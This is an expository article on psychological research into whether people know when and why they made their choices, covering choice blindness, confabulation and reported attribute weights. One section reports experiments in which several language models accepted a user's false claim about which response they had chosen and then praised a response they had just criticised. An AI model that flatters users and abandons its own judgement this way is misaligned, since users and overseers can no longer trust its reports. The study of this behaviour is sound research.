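Wegner had already proposed a general explanation of how people come to feel responsible for an action. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. Each time you think a certain branch is about to move, it does. You would soon feel that you were somehow moving it. The feeling would be much weaker if the thought came after the movement, if a different branch moved, or if you noticed a lumberjack shaking the tree.

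They argue that people are in the same position with their own arms and legs. A person feels that she has willed an action when three conditions hold:

- *Priority:* she thinks of the action shortly before it happens.
- *Consistency:* the thought matches the action.
- *Exclusivity:* she sees no other likely cause.

Wegner and Wheatley modeled their theory on David Hume's account of how people perceive causes (Nahmias, 2005). On their view, the feeling of will is a product of self-interpretation, much as Carruthers thinks awareness of deciding is. They use exclusivity to explain why the feeling is missing in hypnosis. Because the hypnotist names each action before it happens, the person sees the hypnotist's words as its cause and her own thoughts as merely repeating them. Wegner and colleagues explain facilitated communication in the same way, saying that the facilitator sees the client as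 the cause.

The theory also implies that people should feel they willed something they did not do if the right thought comes at the right time. Wegner and Wheatley tested this with 51 students. Each student sat opposite a partner who was secretly working with the researchers, and both rested their fingertips on a small board attached to a computer mouse. They moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 toys. Roughly every 30 seconds, the student heard music, the signal to stop the cursor somewhere. She then rated the stop on a scale from "I allowed the stop to happen" (0) to "I intended to make the stop" (100).

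The student also heard words through her headphones, supposedly as a distraction. In four of the trials, the partner followed secret instructions to bring the cursor to a particular toy, such as the swan. The student heard the word "swan" either 30, 5 or 1 seconds before the stop, or 1 second after it. Students gave higher ratings when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. On average they rated the forced stops at 52, only slightly lower than the stops that the partner had left to them.

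This result is less secure than its fame suggests. The partner often failed to force the stop properly, so only 27 to 40 students gave a usable rating for each timing, and the overall pattern was only just statistically significant. The scale also had no option for "my partner did it", since even the lowest rating meant the student had allowed the stop.

It is also unclear whether the high ratings were mistakes. Students said afterwards that they had often looked for the toys they heard named. If a student had just decided to stop at the swan when her partner stopped there, she was right to say she had intended it, and wrong only if she thought she had caused it. Wegner and Wheatley have some evidence against this. When students were free to stop where they liked, they stopped hardly any closer to a toy they had just heard named (7.6 centimetres away on average) than to one they had not (7.8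 centimetres). But a person can consider stopping at the swan, or even half intend to, without stopping there. The experiment is better evidence that people can be wrong about who made a movement than that they can feel they made a decision when they did not.

### Choosing the circle that turned red

According to Wegner's theory, people infer that they chose something only after they see what happened. In Scientific American's *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will*, Adam Bear asks why, if so, the choice seems to have come first. Bear and Bloom (2016), in *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, looked for an answer in the short delay between an event and a person's awareness of it.

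Participants saw five white circles and were asked to pick one silently, as fast as they could. Between 0.05 and 1 second later, a computer turned a randomly chosen circle red. The participants then said whether they had picked that circle, had picked another, or had run out of time before the colour changed.

The researchers considered only the trials in which people said they had chosen in time. Because the red circle was selected at random, people should have chosen it in about 20 per cent of these trials if their reports were accurate. They said they had chosen it in close to 20 per cent when the delay was long, but in over 30 per cent when it was very short.

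To see what this implies, suppose that in some share *m* of these trials the red circle itself attracted the choice, and that in the rest people matched it only by luck. Then

P(match) = m + (1 − m) × 0.2

If P(match) is 0.30, m is 0.10 / 0.80, or 0.125. So in about one trial in eight, the colour change would have determined a choice the person believed she had already made.

Bear and Bloom's explanation depends on timing. Suppose a circle turns red after 100 milliseconds and the person becomes conscious of the change at 250 milliseconds. In the meantime, her brain has registered the change and drawn her attention to that circle. If she completes her choice at 200 milliseconds, the colour can influence it, even though she experiences the choice before the colour. If the circle turns red after a full second, she has almost certainly chosen by then, so the colour comes too late to influence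 her choice.

Confusion could also explain the excess. People who were unsure what they had picked might have pressed "yes" or "no" at random, which would produce 50 per cent "yes" answers. If they did this in a third of the trials, the total would again be 30 per cent. *A postdictive illusion of choice* (Bownds, 2016) quotes the researchers' solution, which was to repeat the experiment with only two options. People chose between two circles of different colours, and then a third circle appeared in one of those colours. Both honest choices and random button-pressing should then give 50 per cent "yes" answers. According to Why Evolution Is True's *Bear and Bloom* (2016), the figure reached 63 per cent at short delays. By the same calculation, with 0.5 in place of 0.2, the later event would have determined about a quarter of the choices.

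People who merely liked to say "yes" should have done so at every delay. But they might have said "yes" mainly when they were unsure, which would happen more often at short delays. They might also have discarded trials selectively. Someone might be leaning towards one circle when the colour changes. If that circle turns red, she says she had picked it, and if another does, she says she ran out of time. The remaining trials would then contain too many matches, although the colour never affected which circle she favoured.

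A later experiment makes both explanations less likely. In *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2020) showed 25 students two white circles, then changed the colour of both at once, one of them to red. Students could still say "yes" when unsure, and at the shortest delay they discarded 38 per cent of the trials. Yet they no longer claimed to have chosen the red circle more often at short delays. In a second experiment, the researchers briefly flashed two bars beside one of the circles as the colours changed. The effect returned only when the bars were beside the red circle. The illusion therefore seems to depend on something drawing attention to one of the options.

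*A reexamination of postdiction within a free-choice task* (Mizuhara, Muto and Nittono, 2019) also found the effect at delays of 25 to 50 milliseconds, though not at 17. So the basic finding has held up in other laboratories, at least for very fast choices.

It is less certain what people get wrong in this task. They may be wrong about when they decided, choosing late but feeling that they chose early. Or they may be wrong about what they decided, choosing one circle in time but then misremembering their choice as the one that turned red. Shen and colleagues' results fit either account, because attention could alter a fresh memory as well as an unfinished choice. In both cases people put together their report afterwards, since it depends on something that happened after the moment it describes.

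Memory errors probably play some part, at least in some people. *Researchers find a fine timeline between delusion and reality* (2017) describes a follow-up by Bear and colleagues in which people with more delusion-like beliefs claimed too many correct predictions even at delays longer than 250 milliseconds, when most choices should already be complete. *Postdiction in Visual Awareness and Intrinsic Religiosity* suggests that errors at these longer delays arise when people fail to hold their prediction in memory.

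Unlike the students with the shared mouse, these participants made no movement that they could mistake for someone else's, so their error must concern the choice itself. They were probably right that they had made a choice, though they had no reasons for it. The experiment shows that they felt they had already decided a fraction of a second before they did.

### How often is the feeling wrong?

Wegner and Wheatley draw a much broader conclusion from such cases. They hold that unconscious mechanisms produce both our actions and our thoughts about them, and that we are wrong to think the conscious thoughts cause the actions.

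The usual reply is that errors in unusual conditions do not show that the feeling is usually wrong. A car's fuel gauge relies on a float in the tank, and if the float sticks, the gauge can read "full" when the tank is empty. This shows that the gauge measures fuel indirectly, but not that it is normally unreliable, much less that the car runs without fuel. Similarly, people could infer from cues that they have decided and nearly always be right. Wegner and Wheatley themselves accept that the apparent and real causes of an action probably coincide some of the time. Dienes and Perner go further, saying that people's thoughts about their intentions are accurate most of the time.

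This is a good reply to the claim that conscious thoughts never cause actions, but it does not establish how often the feeling is right. The conditions that mislead people also occur outside laboratories, as when helpers misattributed their own sentences during their ordinary work. Wegner and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when a parent helps a small child put on mittens, believes the child did it alone, and is surprised the next day when the child can't.

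To measure how often the feeling of having decided is wrong, researchers need tasks that let them check it against the actual decision without setting out to deceive anyone. Kang and colleagues' moving-dots experiment is one of the few that come close, and most participants' reports in it would be hard to explain if the feeling were usually false.

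## Where the reasons people give for their choices come from

People who know they have made a decision can still be wrong about why they made it. Researchers can catch this mistake only if they know what really influenced the decision, and they seldom do. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) addressed this problem by introducing an influence themselves and then asking people whether it had affected them. They concluded that people may have "little or no direct introspective access to higher order cognitive processes", such as judging and choosing.

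They accepted that a person knows what she is paying attention to, and that she usually knows her feelings and plans better than an outsider does. But they doubted that she can observe what produces those feelings and plans.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known study, 52 passers-by in a shop looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the results from a 1978 follow-up paper. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices, or about 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices. An even split would have been 13 for each pair.

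When the researchers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned its position. Asked directly whether the position could have affected their choice, almost everyone said no, "usually with a worried glance at the interviewer".

The figures show that position influenced the group, but not that it influenced everyone who denied it. About 13 people would have chosen the rightmost pair even if position had no effect, so perhaps 8 of the 21 who chose it did so because of its position. Some of the others may have been right to say that position made no difference to them. But nobody can have chosen a pair because it was actually better in quality.

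It is still unclear why position affected which stockings shoppers chose. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen everything. According to Nakajima and colleagues, one team found the same effect with sports socks, but only when people were in a hurry, and American supermarket shoppers in another study preferred the middle of a row. Nakajima's team proposes that people reach for what is nearest to the hand they use. In a mock shop, the team wrapped a blood-pressure cuff round one of each person's arms to influence which hand they would use. Right-hand users took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and left-hand users took 63 per cent from the leftmost. This may not explain the stocking choices, because people judging quality may behave differently.

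### Outsiders who give the same reasons

Nisbett and Wilson propose that if people cannot observe what caused their choice, they explain it by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice. To answer, they mostly draw on theories they share with others. Under those theories, a fine knit is a reason to like a pair of stockings, but the pair's position at the end of a table is not.

In one example, a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, thought of a likely answer, and checked that his six worst enemies weren't there.

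Working out an answer this way can feel like introspection, partly because people do remember some of their thoughts. The researchers asked an acquaintance how he had just recalled his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He was probably right, but this does not explain how he remembered his uncle's surname.

If people's explanations come from shared theories, outsiders should be able to guess them. Nisbett and Wilson tested this with 81 students, who memorised word pairs and were later asked, for example, to name the first detergent that came to mind. Students who had learned the pair "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the share of answers that matched the ones the pairs were meant to prompt rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason.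 They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. The researchers then described the study to other people, who judged which pairs would have an effect. Their judgements resembled the students' reports, and both tended slightly to favour the pairs that had less effect.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows made the comparison more systematic. They asked women to read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre, and varied five details: whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee at her interview or had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would influence them. The researchers calculated the actual influence of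 each detail by comparing the average ratings of women who had read about it with those of women who had not.

They then measured how closely these three sets of figures correlated. A correlation of 1 means two sets rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Quality | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
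| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. Both groups may have relied on the common belief that a good academic record is a sign of intelligence. For the other three qualities, the readers were largely wrong in much the same way as the outsiders.

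Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess based on a general description of the situation. This is an early form of *observer comparison*, which tests whether the person who made a choice can explain it better than someone else can.

### What the comparison leaves out

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also objected that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data on the job applicant, they found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. They thought researchers should investigate when people have such access instead of whether they have it at all.

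Comparing averages can hide what individuals know. Suppose the spilled coffee makes one reader like the applicant more and another like her less by the same amount, and both report this correctly. The actual and reported influences both average zero. An outsider who guesses that the coffee makes no difference will match both averages but be wrong about both readers.

This does not explain the poor results for likeability, because if every reader had been right, the average report would have been right too. But each correlation in the table is based on only five pairs of averages, so one unusual detail could change it greatly. Each reader also saw only one version of the file, so she could not compare her rating with the one she would have given without the coffee. Adam Morris and colleagues later avoided some of these problems by measuring which factors influenced each person's own choices.

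*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), by John Adair and Barry Spinner, argues that participants may have responded to cues about what the researchers expected. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some people in the shop may have denied that position influenced them to avoid looking foolish. Adair and Spinner also object that similar answers from participants and outsiders are not clear evidence that participants lack access to their own cognitive processes. Outsiders might, for example, imagine reading about the spilled coffee and notice how they react. The two groups could then agree partly because both had consulted their own reactions.

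In the 1980s, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can usually give a reliable report of a thought while they are attending to it. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud may say "six fours are twenty-four, carry the two", and her words will follow the steps she takes. People can also describe the steps soon afterwards, but less reliably, because they forget some and invent others. They are much more likely to go wrong if researchers ask about something they never attended to, or ask *why* they did something, since they then have to work out an answer.

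This could explain the stockings study without implying that people are generally bad at reporting their thoughts. The shoppers probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they had no such thought to report. But thinking aloud would not have revealed the influence of position either. A shopper might have said "this pair feels softest" as she chose, and reported her thought accurately without knowing that position had affected it.

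That shopper may also have given her real reason. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that critics of introspection confuse the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. The last pair's position may have made it seem softer, and the shopper may then have chosen it for its softness. She would then be right about her reason even though she was wrong about the stockings, like Nora, who chose a flat she mistakenly believed was the brightest.

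This defence works only if the stockings seemed softer to her *before* anyone asked why she chose them. Otherwise she confabulated. The researchers recorded only her choice and her later explanation, so they could not tell which had happened.

The defence is less helpful for another of Nisbett and Wilson's results. Some students watched a film while a power saw made a noise in the hall outside. More than half of them later said that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, but their ratings were no lower on average than those of students who had watched without the noise. Unlike the shoppers, who overlooked an influence, these students reported one that had no detectable effect.

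### Choosing one face and explaining another

An invented explanation is easier to recognise when the person never made the choice she is explaining. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them which face they found more attractive. Each person made 15 choices. After some of them, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but three times the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one instead.

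Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, summarise the results. People noticed 13 per cent of the swaps immediately. The figure rose to 26 per cent when the researchers included people who only later showed that they had noticed something. The similarity of the two faces made no significant difference. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose (36 per cent) than when they had only two or five seconds (20 per cent).

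Someone who catches one swap will probably look out for others, so the researchers also calculated detection rates without the trials after a person's first detection. On the remaining trials, people noticed 8 per cent of the swaps immediately and 20 per cent in all. Johansson's team called the failure to notice *choice blindness*.

Many people had no apparent difficulty explaining a choice they had not made. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of someone who had chosen a dark-haired woman but said, while looking at a fair-haired one, "I chose her because I love blondes". This cannot have been the reason for the original choice.

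The 2006 paper compares 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of swapped ones, all collected in a new experiment with 80 people. The researchers had expected huge differences. They thought a person describing a face she had rejected might be less certain and less enthusiastic, give fewer details, or use simpler language because she had to think harder.

They counted words that express doubt or emotion, measured how varied and complex the language was, and looked for features that other researchers had found in lies. They also used a computer program that compares the meanings of texts by tracking which words tend to occur together. With so many tests, a few differences were likely to appear by chance, and none they found was large enough to rule this out. Using the same methods, they easily found differences between men's and women's explanations.

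In a commentary published with the paper, James Moore and Patrick Haggard suggested that people may explain their real choices by the same process that produces explanations for swapped ones. The similarity between the two kinds of explanation is consistent with this but does not establish it. People were looking at a photograph in both cases, and if they mainly described what they saw, their explanations would have sounded alike even if they could have remembered their original reasons.

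The experiment also tests something different from the stockings study, where the shoppers knew which pair they had picked but may have been wrong about why. People who miss a swap are wrong about *what* they chose, and their mistaken reasons follow from that. A person could have known exactly why she preferred the first face when she chose it, then forgotten both the face and the reason ten seconds later.

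### When the new choice sticks

Researchers have since tried the swap on opinions that people might hold more firmly. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Hall and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a survey about moral questions. People noticed between a third and half of the changes at the time. In other cases, they defended the opposite of the position they had taken on a controversial issue.

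A swap can also affect what people choose later. Wu describes a 2014 experiment in which people's later choices between faces tended to follow the preferences the researchers had falsely attributed to them. In another experiment, reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they said they would vote.

These results suggest that people who miss a swap may not simply be wrong about their preferences. Someone may start to prefer the face in her hand while she is talking about it. "I like her eyes" would then be true, and might explain why she chooses that face next time. But it would still be a false explanation of her first choice, and she would not know that she had changed her mind. If Nora's sister convinced her that she had chosen a different flat, Nora might come to want that flat for good reasons that had not influenced her on Thursday.

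### What a guided interview recovers

In the original experiment, people explained their choices while looking at the photograph, and nobody encouraged them to remember the moment of choosing. Petitmengin and colleagues repeated it with 30 students, but for one of each student's three swaps, the experimenter put the photograph face down on the table and interviewed the student about the choice for 17 to 45 minutes before turning it over.

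The interviewer asked the student to go back to the moment when the two photographs appeared, then asked questions such as "When you see the pictures, what happens?" and "What happens after this?" She never asked why the student had chosen the face. If the student began to generalise or justify the choice, she returned to what had happened on this occasion. She was careful not to suggest anything about the faces.

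Some students said they had chosen by laying one face over the other in their minds to compare the features. Others said they had imagined meeting the women, and one wondered how a woman would react to being greeted. Without an interview, students mostly listed features of the face in front of them.

The interviews made students much more likely to notice a swap:

| When the student noticed | After an interview | Without an interview |
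|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 8 | 5 |
| Clearly recalled it at the end | 9 | 4 |
| Gave weaker signs at the end | 3 | 7 |
| Never | 5 | 32 |
| Total swaps | 25 | 48 |

Students noticed 80 per cent of the swaps after an interview and 33 per cent without one. They did so despite the long delay, which would normally make a face harder to remember. Many had therefore kept some memory of the face they chose and could retrieve it with help. People who fail to notice a swap under ordinary conditions may still have that information in memory.

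Much of the difference comes from students who did not say anything immediately. If we count only immediate detections, the rates are 32 and 10 per cent. Some students may have noticed that something was wrong but trusted the experimenter or felt awkward about objecting. The interviewer also knew when the photographs had been swapped, and could have unintentionally hinted that the photograph was worth a second look. The researchers checked their recordings for hints about the faces, but this would not rule out a change in the interviewer's manner.

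Petitmengin's team draw a stronger conclusion, that the interviews gave students reliable access to how they had decided, but the experiment did not test this directly. A student could remember a face well enough to notice that it had been replaced without knowing what made it attractive. She could remember comparing the women's eyes, for example, and still be unaware that she preferred one woman because that woman resembled a friend. To test whether the interviews improve knowledge of reasons, researchers would have to compare students' descriptions with independent evidence of what had influenced them. The team suggest one such check, comparing what people say they looked at with recordings of their eye movements.

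It is also unclear which part of the interview helped. Students repeatedly pictured the faces for up to 45 minutes, and this alone might have helped them remember the right face. An interview that asked them to picture the faces without describing how they had chosen would show whether the questions about the decision added anything.

### Explanations from a divided brain

In the cases so far, it is hard to know what information people had when they explained themselves. A few neurological patients provide clearer examples. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, something a patient sees briefly on the left reaches only the right half of the brain, but the left half usually controls speech.

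In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a split-brain patient two pictures at once. The left half of his brain saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. They asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, which the left half controls, pointed to a chicken, and his left hand pointed to a shovel. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

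The left half of the brain, which was producing the patient's speech, had not received the image of the snow, so it had no access to the likely reason he chose the shovel. But he did not say he was puzzled or had guessed. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter", which makes sense of a person's behaviour using whatever information is available to it.

The case is strong evidence that someone can explain an action fluently and sincerely without access to its cause, and without noticing that anything is missing. It is much weaker evidence about how people with intact brains usually explain themselves, because the operation had cut the main route for information about the snow to reach the half of the brain that spoke.

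Few patients have had the operation, and years of epilepsy may already have changed how their brains worked. Johansson and colleagues point out that clinical cases also provide no way to tell which of healthy people's explanations are invented. Researchers can usually recognise a patient's confabulation because it obviously conflicts with the facts, but healthy people's explanations are generally plausible whether or not they are true.

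### Swapping the choices of people and language models

Companies train chatbots partly on people's judgements about which of two responses is better. Wu tried the swap on this kind of task. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. After some choices, Wu displayed the selected response on a new page and asked the person to justify choosing it. Four times per person, Wu displayed the rejected response as if the person had selected it.

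The raters objected to only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters never objected. One rater chose a response that explained how the planet Venus came to be linked with the name Lucifer. The next page showed a response that wrongly said Lucifer *was* a planet, and the rater praised it as "specific and accurate".

The other 91 per cent were not all cases of blindness. Wu counted a detection only if the rater explicitly wrote that the response was not the one they had selected. Some raters who didn't object still gave reasons that fitted their original choice. Nine raters who never objected later described the trick in a questionnaire. Many raters may also have had only a weak preference to remember, since their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56 per cent of the time, and guessing would match them 50 per cent of the time.

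Wu then tested fifteen language models released in 2024 and 2025. For each of up to 200 pairs of responses, a model chose the better one and explained why. The user then told the model it had made the opposite choice, saying, for instance, "Great, so you preferred Response A" after it had chosen B, and asked what made A stronger.

Nine of the models almost always corrected the user, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5 per cent of trials. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of trials. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 had called response A unhelpful and repetitive, but after the user's remark it praised the same response as focused, clear and relevant.

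In another version, the models gave only the letter of their choice, without an explanation. Four models then accepted the false statement significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still corrected the user almost every time. Wu concludes that some models had succeeded by checking the user's statement against their earlier explanation, not by monitoring themselves.

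In these experiments, the chosen response had disappeared from the human rater's screen, so the rater had to recall what it said or recognise that the new one was different. The model still had the whole conversation as input, including both responses and the letter of its choice. It could correct the user by reading back that letter, as anyone with a copy of the conversation could, or by comparing the two responses again and probably reaching the same verdict. Neither method requires access to the earlier process of choosing, so the nine successful models did not demonstrate such access.

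A model that accepted the false statement had not lost the information, because its answer was still in the conversation, even in the version without explanations. It may have failed to use that record, or it may have gone along with the user. When users correctly stated which response a model had chosen but said that the other was much better, models usually changed their answer. The median rate was 91.4 per cent among the thirteen models that Wu could analyse for this. A model can change its answer under this kind of pressure without being mistaken about what it first chose.

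To reproduce the face swap more closely, researchers would have to change the model's answer in the conversation record from B to A before asking for reasons. Reading back the letter would then mislead the model, and it would need some other sign that it had chosen B to notice the change. That sign would not have to be a memory, because the model could compare the responses again and find that it preferred B.

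### Sometimes, usually or never

People use these experiments to support claims of very different strength. The most modest is that people *sometimes* invent the reasons they give, and the evidence for this is strong. When someone explains her choice by a feature that only the rejected face had, that feature cannot have been her reason for choosing. The split-brain patient's remark about the chicken shed is just as hard to explain any other way.

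It is much harder to show that people *usually* invent their reasons. Researchers would need a representative sample of everyday choices and a way to find out what influenced each one. Nisbett and Wilson say that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions were often wrong too. In the swap experiments, the experimenter creates the mismatch between choice and explanation, so the number of people who miss it does not show how often people are wrong when nobody interferes. Petitmengin's results suggest that how often people are wrong would also depend on how researchers ask.

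Nisbett and Wilson expect people to be right about their reasons when an influence is both noticeable and plausible. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits someone, the victim will know why he dislikes the stranger.

The most radical claim is that people *never* observe what moves them to choose and always have to infer it. Correct explanations do not refute this claim, because the man the stranger hit could be explaining his dislike by applying the general rule that people dislike those who attack them.

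If people explain their own choices better than well-informed observers do, that is some evidence against this claim, because they must be using more than shared theories. But they may still not be observing the causes of their choices. Nisbett and Wilson allow that a person may do better because she knows what she was paying attention to or how she has reacted to similar things before. Nora, for example, might explain her choice better than her sister could because she remembers how long she stood in the kitchen looking at the light.

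## How accurately people can report what they weighed

Researchers can't tell from Nora's single choice of the canal flat how much its light or its closeness to her office counted. But if she chose between a hundred pairs of flats, some bright and remote and others dark and close, they could work out how much each feature counted. They could then ask her how much she thought each had counted and compare her answers with what her choices showed. This method gives each person her own score for accuracy, whereas Nisbett and Wilson compared group averages.

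### Working out weights from choices

An *attribute weight* is how much a feature of the options, such as price, counted in a series of choices. In the standard model, a person scores each option on every attribute, multiplies each score by the attribute's weight and adds up the results. With three attributes, the value of an option is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Each x is the option's score on one attribute, from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. People do not choose the more valuable option every time, so the model gives a probability of choosing option A over option B:

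P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

β measures how closely a person's choices follow the values. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and if it is very large, she almost always takes the option with the higher value. A computer searches for the weights and the β that best fit her choices.

In an invented example, Tom chooses between many pairs of flats that differ in light, price and quiet, then says how much he cared about each quality.

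| | Light | Cheapness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to Tom's choices | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Weights Tom states | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

In one pair, flat A scores 0.9 for light, 0.3 for cheapness and 0.5 for quiet, while flat B scores 0.4, 1.0 and 0.5. With the fitted weights, A is worth 0.72 + 0.12 + 0.15 = 0.99 and B is worth 0.32 + 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.87. If β is 10, Tom should choose A 77 per cent of the time. With his stated weights, A is worth 0.91 and B 0.98, so he should usually choose B. A single choice of A could be due to chance, but over many pairs like this one, one set of weights will predict his choices better than the other.

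To calculate the correlation between the two sets, we first subtract each set's average, 0.5 for both. This leaves 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 for the fitted weights, and 0.2, 0.1 and −0.3 for the stated ones. Multiplying these in pairs and adding gives 0.06 − 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.11. The squares add up to 0.14 for each set, so the correlation is 0.11 / √(0.14 × 0.14), or about 0.79. Tom knows that light mattered most and quiet least, but he thinks the rent counted for more than it did.

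A correlation does not depend on the overall size of the weights. If Tom had halved all his stated weights, the correlation would still be 0.79. Researchers can also average the gaps between the two sets of weights, which here gives (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.13.

### A hundred choices, nine attributes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, which covered five studies with 723 choosers and 421 observers. Each chooser saw 100 pairs of homes to rent or films to watch. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, or plot and dialogue for the films. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, the choosers said how much they had cared about each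 attribute.

The researchers did not assume that everyone adds up weighted scores. They allowed for three shortcuts:

- deciding on a single attribute, for example by always taking the bigger home;
- considering several attributes but giving them all equal weight;
- noticing only which option is better on an attribute, and not by how much.

Some of these can be combined, giving six possible methods, including the full calculation. The computer estimated the probability that a person had used each method. Participants read a description of each shortcut and said how well it matched what they had done.

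| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosers | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Named their method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, compared with 15 per cent of those choosing films. These people could get a perfect correlation just by naming that attribute, but they raised the averages only slightly. People could also score well by knowing which attributes they had ignored. When Morris and colleagues kept only each person's three most heavily weighted attributes, the correlations were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, but only 0.42 for films.

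People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. They identified the right method two to three times as often as chance, which was 17 per cent, but most were wrong about at least one shortcut. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the computer's fitting. When the researchers tested the fitting on simulated choosers whose methods they knew, it failed to identify the right shortcuts for up to a fifth of them.

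The researchers also described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The experts were right about the methods, predicting on average that 36 per cent of people would name theirs correctly. But they expected an average correlation of only 0.44 for the weights. The highest prediction was 0.80, which three of them made. Senior faculty were the furthest off, with an average prediction of 0.32.

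People's accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Together, how well they understood the questions, which method they used and how well the model fitted their choices explained at most about a quarter of this variation. People who rated themselves as more insightful were not reliably more accurate, and neither were those who did better on tests of attention or reasoning. Some of the variation in accuracy may be noise, since each person's correlation rests on only nine pairs of numbers.

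### What the observers could not tell

The choosers might have worked out their weights from their own choices, or from common beliefs about what people want in a home. To test this, Morris and colleagues paired each observer with one chooser. Unlike Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, who had only a general description of the situation, the observers saw all 100 pairs and clicked on whatever the chooser had picked. They then answered the same questions about the chooser's weights and method. Only the observers could earn a bonus for accuracy.

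The choosers still did better than the observers. Their average correlation was 0.80 for homes and 0.57 for films, compared with about 0.63 and 0.32 for the observers. They were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to name the method correctly, though the evidence for this advantage was weaker.

By Nisbett and Wilson's standard, the evidence of introspection is the gap between the two groups, so a chooser's score of 0.63 for homes is not evidence by itself, though it sounds impressive. The gap was larger for films, even though choosers were less accurate about films than about homes.

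Even this gap does not prove that the choosers introspected. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that a chooser might draw on memories of similar choices or on a theory about herself, such as that she hates cramped rooms. Morris and colleagues think such memories and theories are unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Observers who resembled their chooser in age, race and similar respects were also no more accurate than other observers. But two people of the same age and background can have very different theories about themselves, so this second finding is weak evidence.

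A chooser may also remember that she kept thinking "too small" during the experiment. If she inferred her weights from that memory, she would be interpreting inner speech, which an observer can't hear.

It also matters that the observers were human, because the computer fitted the weights using only the choices. An observer who could analyse the choices equally well would get exactly the same weights. The choosers knew more than people who had watched a hundred choices once, but no more than could be worked out from the choices.

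Morris and colleagues suggest a stricter test in which researchers change how people choose in a way they would not expect. Subtle visual cues can shift how much weight people give an attribute. If people who saw such a cue could report the shift correctly, it would be hard to explain their success by common sense or by theories they already held about themselves.

### How much the task helped

The task probably made it easier for people to know how they were choosing. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they made their choices, but did not tell them they would have to report it. They also had to wait seven seconds before each choice. Both applied to every participant, so the experiments do not show how much difference they made.

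Repetition may have helped too. After ten pairs, a person might think "I'll just go by size" and follow that rule for the other ninety. She would only have to remember the rule, which is much easier than noticing what swayed her each time. People who weighed several attributes are less likely to have done this, but they were also fairly accurate. Repetition could also have made people less aware by turning the choices into a habit.

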